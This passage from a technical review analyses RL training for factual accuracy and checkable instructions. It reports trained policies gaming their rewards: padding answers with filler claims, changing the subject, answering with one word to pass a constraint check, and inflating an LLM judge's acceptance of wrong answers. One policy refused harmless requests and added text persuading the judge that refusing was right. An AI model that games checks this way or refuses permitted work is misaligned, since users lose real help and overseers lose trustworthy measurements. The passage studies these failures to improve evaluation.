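| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, heavy detail weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

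Rewarding precision alone raised it by almost 25 points and increased the number of supported claims. Adding a small bonus for detail improved both measures further. A team that looked only at these factual measures would have chosen the policy with a win rate of 36.9%, the lowest of the five. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues read its answers, they found more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. The win rate detected this problem, since it fell while both factual measures rose.

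The judge's length bias probably doesn't explain the losses. The policy trained on precision alone and the one trained on precision plus the judge both made about 40 claims per answer, yet their win rates differed by 11 points. The policy with the 36.9% win rate made slightly more claims than the starting model, so a preference for longer answers should, if anything, have helped it.

The size of the drop from 43.5% to 36.9% is harder to explain, given how little the detail bonus adds to the reward. The results show only one training run per reward, so some of the drop may be chance variation between runs.

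Adding the judge raised the win rate to 54.4% but lowered precision by 1.6 points. With the heavy detail weight, the win rate fell below 50% again. At that weight, an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 can make up for a lost comparison by adding about 14 filler claims, compared with about 25 without a detail bonus.

The two lowest win rates are stronger evidence than the 54.4%, because the reward for those two policies did not include a judge's verdicts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues argue that a gain with GPT-4o as the judge, after training with a much weaker one, suggests that the method does not depend on a particular judge. That is reasonable, but both judges could be biased toward the same style.

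They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. For each prompt they sampled ten answers and, among pairs whose lengths were within 10% of each other, chose the one with the largest difference in precision. The resulting policy had a precision of 67.8%, almost the same as the 68.1% of the policy trained with the judge, but it won only 37.8% of its comparisons, so matching the lengths had not preserved the quality of the answers.

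Offline training explains only part of the 17-point difference between DPO and the best online policy. The DPO pairs also contained no information about relevance, and online training without the judge reached only 43.5%. On these figures, about 11 of the 17 points are associated with the judge term.

### The datasets behind the average

The 54.4% is an unweighted average of six win rates, most of which come from small sets of prompts. The intervals below assume few ties.

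| Dataset | Prompts | Precision before and after | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 250 | 60.0%, 79.4% | 65.2% | 59.3% to 71.1% |
| Biography | 183 | 25.9%, 47.1% | 59.8% | 52.7% to 66.9% |
| FactBench-Hard | 532 | 53.3%, 77.1% | 52.8% | 48.6% to 57.0% |
| FAVA | 141 | 48.3%, 70.3% | 51.3% | 43.0% to 59.6% |
| AlpacaFact | 241 | 60.2%, 79.7% | 50.4% | 44.1% to 56.7% |
| Factory-Hard | not given | 22.2%, 54.8% | 47.1% | – |

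Only LongFact and Biography show a clear improvement. The result for FAVA is too imprecise to rule out a loss of five points. LongFact also raises the overall average, and the other five average 52.3%. The policy had an advantage on LongFact because a language model had written the training prompts using questions from another part of LongFact as examples.

On Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions that people had checked, the policy lost slightly more often than it won. Its win rate of 47.1% is weak evidence on its own, because it would take about 1,140 prompts for that rate to count as a significant loss. It is more worrying given that precision rose by 33 points, the largest gain on any dataset, and the number of supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2. The DPO policy also made more than twice as many supported claims as the starting model, yet its win rate here was its lowest, at 30.1%.

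Training had taught the model few new facts, if any. Reasoning before answering may have helped it recall more of what it knew, but filler claims would also produce this pattern. Someone would have to read the answers to find out which explanation is right.

### Winning with more false claims

In two comparisons from the same experiments, the less accurate model had the higher win rate. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared two existing reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, with similar models that answer directly. GPT-4o was again the judge.

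| Reasoning model | Compared with | Win rate | Precision | Other model's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 68.0% | 38.3% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 44.7% | 55.0% |

QwQ-32B won more than two thirds of its comparisons although its precision was 13 points lower. It gave more supported claims per answer, 27.3 against 21.9, so GPT-4o may have been rewarding useful detail. That can't explain GPT-4o's preference for DeepSeek-R1, whose answers contained fewer supported claims than those of the model it was compared with, and a larger share of unsupported ones.

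The starkest example is Factory-Hard, where both Qwen models averaged about nine supported claims per answer. Judging by their precision, QwQ-32B made roughly 63 claims per answer and Qwen2.5-32B roughly 39. QwQ-32B therefore made about 24 more unsupported claims per answer, and it won 75.7% of the comparisons.

Its answers may have been better in other ways, so GPT-4o's overall preference was not necessarily wrong. But anyone who used the win rate to check accuracy would have drawn the wrong conclusion. In training for factual accuracy, a win rate can show that answers have become less relevant or less useful, but it cannot replace counting false claims.

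The win rate is just as necessary as the factual measure. A model trained with FAITH on short questions wrote biographies that averaged three words, against 274 for the untrained model. Yet the FAITH model had the highest precision of the six models compared below.

### A reward that does not pay for filler

Chen, Asai and colleagues saw a similar loss of quality in Qwen3-8B when the reward was the percentage of supported claims. Their method instead gives an answer a reward of 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

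Under this binary reward, an extra true claim doesn't raise the reward, but a single false claim loses all of it. If every claim has a 98% chance of being correct, an answer with 20 claims is free of errors 67% of the time and one with 30 claims only 55% of the time. Training therefore no longer rewards filler, but it still favors short answers, which is why this method needed a strong enough KL penalty.

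The table compares the two rewards. The figures for false claims are averages for long answers on two datasets, and both benchmark scores are adjusted for length or style.

| Model | Reward | False claims | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none (starting model) | 61.9% | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | percentage supported | 40.6% | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | binary | 37.5% | 53.9 | 17.9 |
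| Qwen3-4B | none (starting model) | 66.2% | 41.7 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | percentage supported | 46.9% | 38.4 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | binary | 37.7% | 43.0 | 12.5 |

For the larger model, Chen, Asai and colleagues report that the AlpacaEval score fell by a relative 22.8% (12.5 points) under the percentage reward and 1.4% (0.8 points) under the binary one. With 805 prompts, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of at most about 2.5 points, so the first loss is clear, but the second is consistent with either no change or a loss of several points. The larger loss came after 1,000 training steps, half the usual length of their runs.

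The smaller model lost only 3.3 points under the percentage reward, which would not be convincing evidence on its own. A narrow reward evidently harms some models more than others, even within one family.

The binary reward made answers shorter. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only slightly, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the policy had mostly removed errors. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval was also stable, at 59.4% before training and 59.3% after, so the stable result does not depend on the length correction.

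A yes-or-no reward was not enough to maintain quality, which still fell when Chen, Asai and colleagues tried giving 1 to any answer in which at least about half the claims had support. Filler can lift an answer over that threshold, but it cannot make up for a contradiction when a single error fails the whole answer. Rewarding the percentage of claims that the documents did not contradict had the same weakness, and the policy produced correct but less relevant statements.

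### FLAME and its baseline

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, protected quality when selecting the training data. It trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 in two stages, first on example answers and then with DPO. For questions that needed facts, the examples came from the model's own earlier answers, because human-written ones could teach it to state things it did not know. The second stage combined ordinary preference pairs with pairs chosen for factual precision. It left out any factual pair whose two answers differed by more than half a point on a five-point scale for following instructions.

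The finished model's precision on biographies was 47.9%, compared with 42.3% for a model trained in the standard way. It won 51.2% of comparisons with the standard model on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a result precise enough to rule out a loss of three points.

Training on the factual pairs alone seems to have improved the model, though less than ordinary preference training did. Its win rate of 40.8% looks like damage from another narrow reward only because the baseline was the standard model, which had gone through a full round of ordinary preference training. Before factual training, the model had won just 27.1% against the same baseline. Chaining the two results with the Bradley–Terry model suggests that the factually trained model would beat its own starting model about 65% of the time. Its answers were also a fifth shorter than the baseline's, which probably lowered its win rate.

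### Repeating the experiments

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with five published methods, including FLAME. Their version of FLAME won only 37.7% of comparisons with the standard model, or 38.6% after length control, compared with the published 51.2%. It still improved factual precision on biographies, by 2.6 points over the standard model, compared with 5.6 in the original.

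Sampling error cannot explain a 13-point difference in win rate on this many prompts. Amatya and colleagues had to replace unreleased reward models and a judge that OpenAI had retired, and they say they cannot isolate the cause from a single run.

The results after each stage offer a clue, however.

| Model, compared with the standard model | Published win rate | Reproduced win rate |
|---|---|---|
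| Ordinary first stage only | 27.1% | 26.1% |
| FLAME, first stage only | 29.1% | 19.3% |
| FLAME, both stages | 51.2% | 37.7% |

The reproduction's win rate was already well below the original's after the first stage. The gap in log-odds was 0.54 at that point and 0.55 at the end, so DPO improved the win rate by about the same amount in both studies. The replacement reward models were not used until the DPO stage, and the ordinary first-stage model's win rate under the new judge was nearly the same as the published one. The most likely cause is therefore the first-stage training data, which Amatya and colleagues had to rebuild without some of the original material. A win rate near 50% in a published paper may depend on such details, so a team that adopts the recipe still has to run its own check.

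### Filler claims despite the judge

Amatya and colleagues also reran the online method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, using the same 8-billion-parameter model. They left out the judge term by mistake in the first run and included it with a weight of 0.1 in the second. In both runs, biographies with more filler claims tended to earn higher rewards.

Some answers from the first run closely resemble the one about Leon Wildes. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the policy wrote that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. The precision term gave this answer 0.93. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the policy described the Shaolin Temple, and that answer earned 0.84.

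Adding the missing judge term would not have removed the incentive to give these answers. A plain admission of ignorance contains no checkable claims, so it earns 0 for precision and at most 0.1 from the judge. A relevant biography with the rerun's average precision of 34% would earn less than 0.45 even if it won its comparison. When the model knows little about a subject, changing the subject earns more reward than either honest alternative, and a bonus of 0.1 is far too small to change that.

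In the second run, the judge preferred the policy's answer in about a third of cases, which added only 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3. The judge was comparing the policy's answers with its own, so a win rate of one third is weaker evidence of a serious loss than it would normally be. We can't tell whether it is low without knowing how often the judge would prefer the starting model's answers in the same set-up.

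These results show that filler raises the reward, but they are much weaker evidence that training increased the amount of filler. The next table gives the share of supported claims that a language model did not label relevant. FactAlign and KnowRL are two of the other methods compared.

| Model | Filler share, biographies | Filler share, Alpaca-Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12% | 20% |
| Rerun of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | 11% | 25% |
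| FLAME | 8% | 20% |
| FactAlign | 11% | 20% |
| KnowRL | 12% | 19% |

With every method that gave long answers, about two fifths of the biographies contained at least one filler claim. The rerun stands out only on Alpaca-Fact, a set of general fact-seeking questions, where the gap is about five percentage points. The untrained model already writes plenty of filler, so finding some after training does not prove reward hacking.

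The rerun was also small, lasting 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and updating only small added sets of weights, called adapters, instead of the whole model. Precision hardly changed, from 35.1% to 34.2% on biographies and from 61.8% to 62.4% on Alpaca-Fact. The policy had barely learned to raise its reward, so it had little chance to exploit it. Full training could produce much more filler, or the judge term could become more effective as the policy improves. The published Biography win rate of 59.8% is some evidence that the fully trained policy did not usually change the subject.

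Amatya and colleagues report no win rate from an outside judge for this rerun, so it is unclear whether the quality check would have detected the filler.

Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions, fell from 41.6% to 23.1%, a loss that a win rate on long answers would miss. Nearly all of the drop happened while the model was learning from example answers, before RL began. A team that takes its baseline answers from the model at the start of RL would leave this earlier drop out of the comparison.

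A more direct way to prevent filler is to specify which facts an answer should contain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, sample eight answers to each question from the original model, verify the claims, and keep the important supported ones as a checklist. Part of the reward is the share of the checklist that the policy's answer covers, so unrelated facts don't increase it. Another part is the average estimated truthfulness of the answer's claims, which safe filler could still raise. They keep a general preference score in the reward, also with a weight of 0.1, and report a judge's win rate alongside precision and coverage.

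### What human readers could settle

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people check their results. They cite an estimate of $4 to verify the facts in one long answer. At that price, checking one policy on the five datasets of known size would cost about $5,400.

Two of Amatya and colleagues independently labelled 300 claims, which gives some human evidence about the automatic labels. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. It often rejects a true claim because the search finds no support for it. Training on these verdicts creates an incentive to state facts that are easy to find online, and general statements about immigration law are easier to confirm than details of one lawyer's career.

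The labels for relevance were less reliable. The two annotators confirmed 99% of the claims labelled relevant but only 55% of those labelled irrelevant, so the filler shares in the table are probably too high. Whether a fact is filler also depends on the reader. The starting model's sample answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York included the made-up claim that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine had worked there as a psychiatrist. The trained policy's answer left out that claim but included the statement that the hospital is "equipped to handle emergency situations". Most people would probably accept this change, though some might find the new answer bland.

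The larger uncertainty is whether the judge term made the answers better for people or only made GPT-4o choose them more often. People could test this without checking facts by comparing answers from the policy trained on precision alone with answers from the policy trained on precision and the judge, since the two have almost the same precision and number of claims. Their win rates against the starting model, 43.5% and 54.4%, imply that the second would beat the first about 61% of the time. If people prefer the second policy's answers at that rate, about 165 comparisons, not counting ties, would be enough to detect the preference with 80% power.

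## What judges found in training for checkable instructions

Automatic fact checking is noisy, so checker errors may be part of the reason a policy trained on it gets worse. A short program can check rules about the form of an answer, such as how many words or numbers it contains, almost without error. When a policy trained on these rules gets worse, the cause is mostly what the reward leaves out.

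### Meeting the constraint without answering

In IF-RLVR, each training prompt combines a request with one or more constraints. The request might be to explain what a piece of code does, and the constraint to use no word more than five times. A small program, the verifier, returns 1 if the answer meets the constraint and 0 if it does not. With n constraints, a common form of the reward is

reward = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

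*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik et al., 2025) describes the method and gives each constraint its own weight. In both versions, an answer can earn the full reward regardless of the request.

The code example comes from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. Before training, the model explained the code in three sentences that met the constraint. After IF-RLVR, its entire answer was the word "config", which also met the constraint.

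Long answers can have just as little substance. One prompt from Pyatkin and colleagues is about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. The answer must include at least 972 words, six highlighted passages and several keywords, including "interview" and "shoulder". The trained policy repeated the keywords over and over in bold type.

In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured such shortcuts without a judge. They wrote trap prompts that invite a known trick, such as copying the placeholder when asked for a blog title in the form "<<title>>". A script checks for the trick, and the result never enters the reward. When scripts alone supplied the reward, a 7-billion-parameter policy used a trick on up to 65.74% of the trap prompts. Hacking rates stayed high even with a KL penalty. Guo and colleagues then also required an LLM to confirm that each answer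 fulfilled the user's intent, which they report cut the rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. Trap prompts reveal only tricks that someone has anticipated, so a team still needs a broader measure of quality.

### The effect on ordinary questions

Pyatkin and colleagues applied IF-RLVR to Tülu 3, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, starting from its DPO checkpoint. Their main test, IFBench, has 300 prompts, most of them from real users, with added constraints of types that were not used in training. IFEval is an older test whose constraint types were used in training. The last column of the table shows results for a modified reward, explained below.

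| Test | Starting model | IF-RLVR | IF-RLVR with preference gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

AlpacaEval's prompts have no added constraints, so the policy only had to answer the question, yet its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that drop corresponds to a win rate of about 35% against the starting model. Pyatkin and colleagues call the harm to other abilities slight, which is fair for school mathematics and general knowledge, where scores fell by 1.1 and 2.3 points. But a team that tracked only those two scores would have missed the much larger drop on AlpacaEval.

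Training on constraints does not always have this effect. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used programs to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model to check style and content, which made up about 78% of the constraints. This training raised an earlier Tülu 3 checkpoint, taken before DPO, from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval, but that model had a lot of room to improve. A small DeepSeek reasoning model is a better test, and its score fell only from 16.6 to 15.5, well within sampling error. The model that checked style and content had to read each answer, which probably kept one-word answers and keyword lists from getting high rewards.

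Larger training runs give mixed results. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report scores for their open models before and after an RL stage that included checkable instructions. The "Think" models write out their reasoning before answering, while the "Instruct" models answer directly.

| Model | IFBench before and after RL | AlpacaEval before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 28.3, 41.6 | 50.6, 52.1 |
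| 7B Instruct | 29.3, 32.3 | 43.3, 40.9 |
| 32B Think, 750 steps | 34.4, 47.6 | 78.6, 74.2 |
| 32B Think, 2,300 steps | 34.4, 68.1 | 78.6, 69.1 |

Repeated AlpacaEval runs on the same model had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so neither change at 7B is far outside the noise. The 9.5-point loss at 32B is well outside it, and it erased the model's entire gain from DPO. The final model still beat GPT-4 Turbo 69.1% of the time, but combining the two models' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo suggests that the final model would beat the pre-RL checkpoint only about 38% of the time.

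The constraints may not have caused all of this, because the same RL stage trained the model on mathematics, code and general chat. The longer run also raised the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 70.7 to 78.1, and some teams would accept that trade-off.

### A preference model as a gate

The modified reward in the first table uses a preference model (a reward model trained on human preferences). If an answer meets no constraint, its reward stays as it was. If it meets at least one, the preference model scores it, and the reward becomes

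- v + 1 if the score is above 7
- v − 0.5 if the score is 7 or lower

where v is the verifiers' reward and 7 is roughly the preference model's average score. On a prompt with one constraint of weight 1, a good answer that meets it earns 2, a poor answer that meets it earns 0.5, and an answer that misses it earns 0.

With two such constraints, a good answer that meets only one gets a reward of 2, while a poor answer that meets both gets 1.5. The preference model's score therefore outweighs a whole constraint. Consistent with this, the loss on AlpacaEval shrank from 12.2 points to 1.9, and the gain on IFBench shrank from 19.1 points to 4.5. Some of the drop in the IFBench gain may come from a shorter run, since Pyatkin and colleagues trained this policy for 1,100 steps and describe 2,000 as typical.

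### Quality on prompts with constraints

AlpacaEval shows whether damage has spread to ordinary questions. For the constrained prompts themselves, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to score IFBench answers from 1 to 10. The experiments covered five model settings: two small Qwen3 models, each with and without written reasoning, and the same Tülu 3 checkpoint. The table gives the average scores, including those for CALIF, the paper's proposed remedy.

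| | Constraint satisfaction | Judged quality |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| IF-RLVR | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

IF-RLVR lowered quality in all five settings. Quality fell most on constraints about individual words, such as a ban on repetition. The starting models did worst on these constraints, and the trained policies satisfied them with much shorter answers.

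The same paper compared three pairs of Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RL. In each pair, the later checkpoint met more constraints but received lower quality scores. The Olmo models' AlpacaEval results did not decline uniformly, which suggests that some policies neglect the request mainly when it comes with a constraint.

Frontier models show a similar pattern. On IFBench, models that met more constraints tended to give lower-quality answers, as measured by the average of scores from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of the models scored well on the requests without the constraints, so a lack of ability does not explain the difference. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with an explanation that scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00.

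### How CALIF works

CALIF, short for calibrated likelihood for instruction following, uses the starting model to measure whether an answer still fits the request. It needs no judge during training. The idea comes from Bayes' rule. With x for the request, c for the constraints and y for the answer,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The first term on the right is high when the answer meets the constraints, which the verifiers measure. The second term is high when the answer would be a likely reply to the request without the constraints, and IF-RLVR does not account for it. The last term is the same for every answer.

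CALIF estimates the missing term by showing the starting model only the request and averaging the log-probability it gives to each token of the answer. For Qwen3-1.7B, IF-RLVR lowered this average, ℓ, from −1.50 to −5.91, because a reply such as "config" is very unlikely when the request is for an explanation.

Before training, the starting model answers every training prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. A script calculates ℓ for both answers. The constrained answer's ℓ becomes the lower limit of a band, and the unconstrained answer's ℓ becomes the upper limit. During training, the reward for each new answer depends on where its ℓ falls relative to this band.

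| Position of ℓ | Reward |
|---|---|
| below the band | the verifiers' reward |
| inside the band | the verifiers' reward, plus 0.1 if the answer meets any constraint |
| above the band | 0 |

Suppose the band runs from −1.5 to −0.8 and three answers meet the constraint. A one-word reply with ℓ = −5 gets a reward of 1.0, a proper explanation with ℓ = −1.1 gets 1.1, and an answer that repeats a stock phrase, with ℓ = −0.3, gets 0. If the constrained answer is the more likely of the two reference answers, no band exists, and CALIF applies only the upper limit.

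The bonus is too small to make up for a missed constraint. Training prompts have at most five constraints, so each is worth at least 0.2, while an answer inside the band earns a bonus of 0.1. Below the upper limit, the bonus only affects the ranking of answers that meet the same number of constraints, but GRPO's rescaling can turn even that small difference into a strong signal.

### Why the band needs an upper limit

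A simpler method is to reward likelihood directly, with a bonus of 0.1 × e^ℓ for any answer that meets a constraint. When the researchers tried this on Qwen3-1.7B, ℓ rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The average answer grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and the policy had started to repeat itself.

Repetition raises the bonus because a language model gives a high probability to a phrase that has already appeared several times. If a 100-token answer has an average log-probability of −1.5, adding 900 repeated tokens that average −0.1 raises the average for the whole text to −0.24. This more than triples the bonus, even though the repetition makes the answer worse.

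The lower limit matters just as much. The next table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B when the researchers removed one limit at a time.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Judged quality | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| IF-RLVR | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |

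A stronger KL penalty (β = 0.05) brought the quality of IF-RLVR back to 3.98, but constraint satisfaction was then only 23.00%, less than one percentage point above the starting model. CALIF kept more of the gain in constraint satisfaction at the same quality, though across the five settings it still lost more than half of IF-RLVR's gain.

The band is a proxy for quality and depends on what the starting model tends to write. An original answer that the starting model would rarely write falls below the band and misses the bonus, while a plain, correct answer that is more predictable than the reference earns no reward at all. CALIF is therefore better suited to preserving the quality of a good starting model than to improving a weak one.

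### The judge's question

Pyatkin and colleagues removed the constraints from the request before showing it to the judge, and *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* did the same. Both gave the judge the same instructions, which list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity as criteria. The instructions also tell the judge to consider how well the answer conforms to the constraints, even though the judge can't see them.

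It makes sense to leave the constraints out because the verifiers have already checked them, and an LLM may do that job badly. Peng and colleagues tested this on pairs of answers in which one broke a constraint on length, format or keywords. The reasoning model QwQ-32B identified the better answer in 31.5% of these pairs, compared with 60.6% for programs. Newer judges are probably better at counting, but they still have no advantage over a program.

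The drawback is that the judge penalises the policy for any loss of quality the constraint causes. The extreme cases are IFBench constraints that tell the model to repeat the request without answering it, or to output one given sentence and ignore everything else. The judge would score a perfectly obedient response close to 1. Pyatkin and colleagues checked samples by hand to avoid prompts where a model could satisfy only the request or only the constraint, but these constraints conflict with the request by design. Many other constraints reduce quality less severely. For example, a summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet will be worse than an unconstrained one, however skilled the writer.

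The effect on a win rate could be large. Suppose a policy learns to meet the constraints on an extra 18% of prompts, about the average gain from IF-RLVR in the five settings. Suppose also that each of these answers has to lose some content to do so, and that the other 82% of comparisons are even. A judge that can't see the constraints would prefer the starting model's answer on all of the 18%, so the policy's win rate would be 0.82 × 50% = 41%. The quality check would then raise an alarm even though the policy had only become better at following the constraints.

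To separate the two explanations, we can take the prompts where the trained policy met the constraints and compare how quality changed when the starting model had also met them with how it changed when the starting model had not.

| Starting model's answer | Change under IF-RLVR | Change under CALIF |
|---|---|---|
| met the constraints | −1.26 | +0.01 |
| failed the constraints | −2.05 | −0.28 |

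The constraints themselves can't explain the 1.26-point loss in the first row, because the starting model wrote better answers to the same prompts under the same constraints. In the example with the code, the score fell from 7 to 1.

The second row is harder to interpret, because the starting model's answers had the advantage of ignoring the constraints. If hacking lowered scores there by about as much as in the first row, following the constraints would account for the remaining 0.8 or so of the 2.05 points lost. CALIF's loss of 0.28 points suggests that following constraints can lower scores by even less. But IF-RLVR learned to pass more prompts than CALIF did, probably including harder ones, so the two figures in that row describe different sets of prompts.

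Tests that give credit for obeying constraints also point to real damage. On three benchmarks that score both constraints and content, IF-RLVR beat the starting models in only 14 of 45 comparisons, while CALIF beat them in 40. The fall on AlpacaEval, whose prompts had no added constraints, is further evidence.

The comparison of frontier models has no such control. Quality would tend to fall as constraint satisfaction rose even if every model wrote the best answer its constraints allowed. The comparison's clearest evidence is individual answers like DeepSeek's, since a full explanation can easily contain exactly five numbers.

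To check quality in this kind of training, a team could show the judge the whole prompt and the verifiers' results, and ask which answer serves the user better. It could also compare only pairs in which both answers meet the constraints, so that neither gains from ignoring them. The second method gives a cleaner comparison but discards many prompts. If the starting model meets the constraints on 27% of IFBench's 300 prompts, at most 81 pairs remain, and the 95% interval for the win rate is about ±11 points.

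### Single scores and win rates

Most of these results are averages of single-answer scores. Unlike a win rate, these scores show how much worse the answers became. A policy that writes slightly worse answers and one that writes "config" could both lose 80% of their comparisons, but a fall from 4.51 to 2.96 on a ten-point scale suggests that many answers became nearly useless.

The researchers also compared CALIF and IF-RLVR pairwise. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 1,500 pairs in both orders, and a method won a pair only if both verdicts favoured it. CALIF won 1,065 pairs, lost 222 and tied 213, for a win rate of 78.10%. The rate ranged from 71.83% to 83.33% across the five settings.

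Breaking constraints can explain at most part of CALIF's 78.10% win rate. CALIF's answers meet fewer constraints than IF-RLVR's, which could give them an unfair advantage if the judge gives constraints little weight. But IF-RLVR met the constraints on about 45% of prompts. Even if CALIF had broken them on all of those prompts and won every time for that reason, it would still need to win on about 60% of the rest to reach 78.10%.

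This comparison shows that CALIF does less damage than IF-RLVR, but a quality check is meant to show whether the policy is worse than its starting model. The evidence on that is the average scores, 4.59 for CALIF and 4.51 for the starting models. Answers scored separately often tie, so these averages could hide a small loss. The researchers could test for one by having the judge directly compare CALIF's answers with the starting models' answers to the same prompts.

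## Policies that learn to please the judge

Once a judge's verdict is part of the reward, training favors answers the judge overrates. In the earlier notation, J = Q + E, where J is the judge's measurement, Q is real quality and E is the judge's error. GRPO receives only J, so it raises whichever of Q and E is easier to raise, which will often be E when the policy is near the limit of its ability.

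Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the two parts separately on school mathematics, where every problem has a known answer. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered in a format that left it little room to reason, so it got only about a fifth of the problems right. The same model judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then

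acceptance rate = a × t + (1 − a) × f

Before training, the judge's acceptance rate was 0.21 × 0.96 + 0.79 × 0.65 = 0.72. After two rounds it averaged 0.94 over three runs, while accuracy was still 0.20. The rise came from f, the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, which went from 0.65 to 0.91 in one of the runs. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones and changed nothing else, the judge's inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by three points.

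The formula also implies that a judge can overstate accuracy by at most 1 − a, even if it accepts every answer, so a policy that already gets most answers right has little to gain from fooling it. When the model could reason step by step, it started at 84% correct, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was 9 points instead of 74. This limit is less useful for win rates. If the policy's answers are actually worse on 60% of prompts, the reported win rate could still be as high as 100%, because the judge can get all of those prompts wrong.

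### Training against imitations of a reference judge

Liu and colleagues ran the most thorough study of this problem in open-ended tasks. They tested whether a training judge is harder to exploit if it reasons in writing before giving a score. Their reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to a broad mix of prompts from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 examples to predict those scores.

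The non-reasoning judges learned only the reference judge's scores. The reasoning judges first learned both its scores and its written reasoning, then were trained with RL to predict the scores. Each judge supplied the whole reward for GRPO training of three chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. During training, which lasted up to 1,200 steps, the reference judge graded the models' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

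With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from the judge used to train them. Their scores from the reference judge peaked and then fell, as in the 2022 experiments. The principle behind the quality check held up here, because a separate judge's scores showed a decline that didn't appear in the training judge's scores.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, both scores rose. The reference score climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. A team watching the two curves would have concluded that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

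Testing the judges beforehand would not have shown which result to expect. The table gives each judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

| Training judge | Agreement | Reference score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | fell |
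| 8B, reasoning, trained by RL alone | 86.0 | fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | rose |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | rose |

The judge with the highest agreement led to a fall, and the one with the lowest led to a rise. The two successful judges had both been trained on the reference judge's reasoning. A plausible explanation is that they learned its weaknesses along with its standards, so the reference judge was likely to overrate the same answers they did.

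### High scores for refusing the task

Liu and colleagues then read about 100 of the answers. The Llama policy was consistently refusing ordinary, harmless requests and adding text that persuaded the judge, gpt-oss-120b, that refusing was correct. The judge's instructions already told it to look for answers written to manipulate the score and to rate them very poorly. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, but the judge still missed it.

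They also tested the policy on the second version of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. GPT-4.1 was not used in training, and it compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. The prompts also came from a different source. The table gives style-controlled win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and against o3-mini for the hard prompts.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
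|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B policy, rewarded by comparisons | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B policy, rewarded by scores | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.2% | 27.4% |
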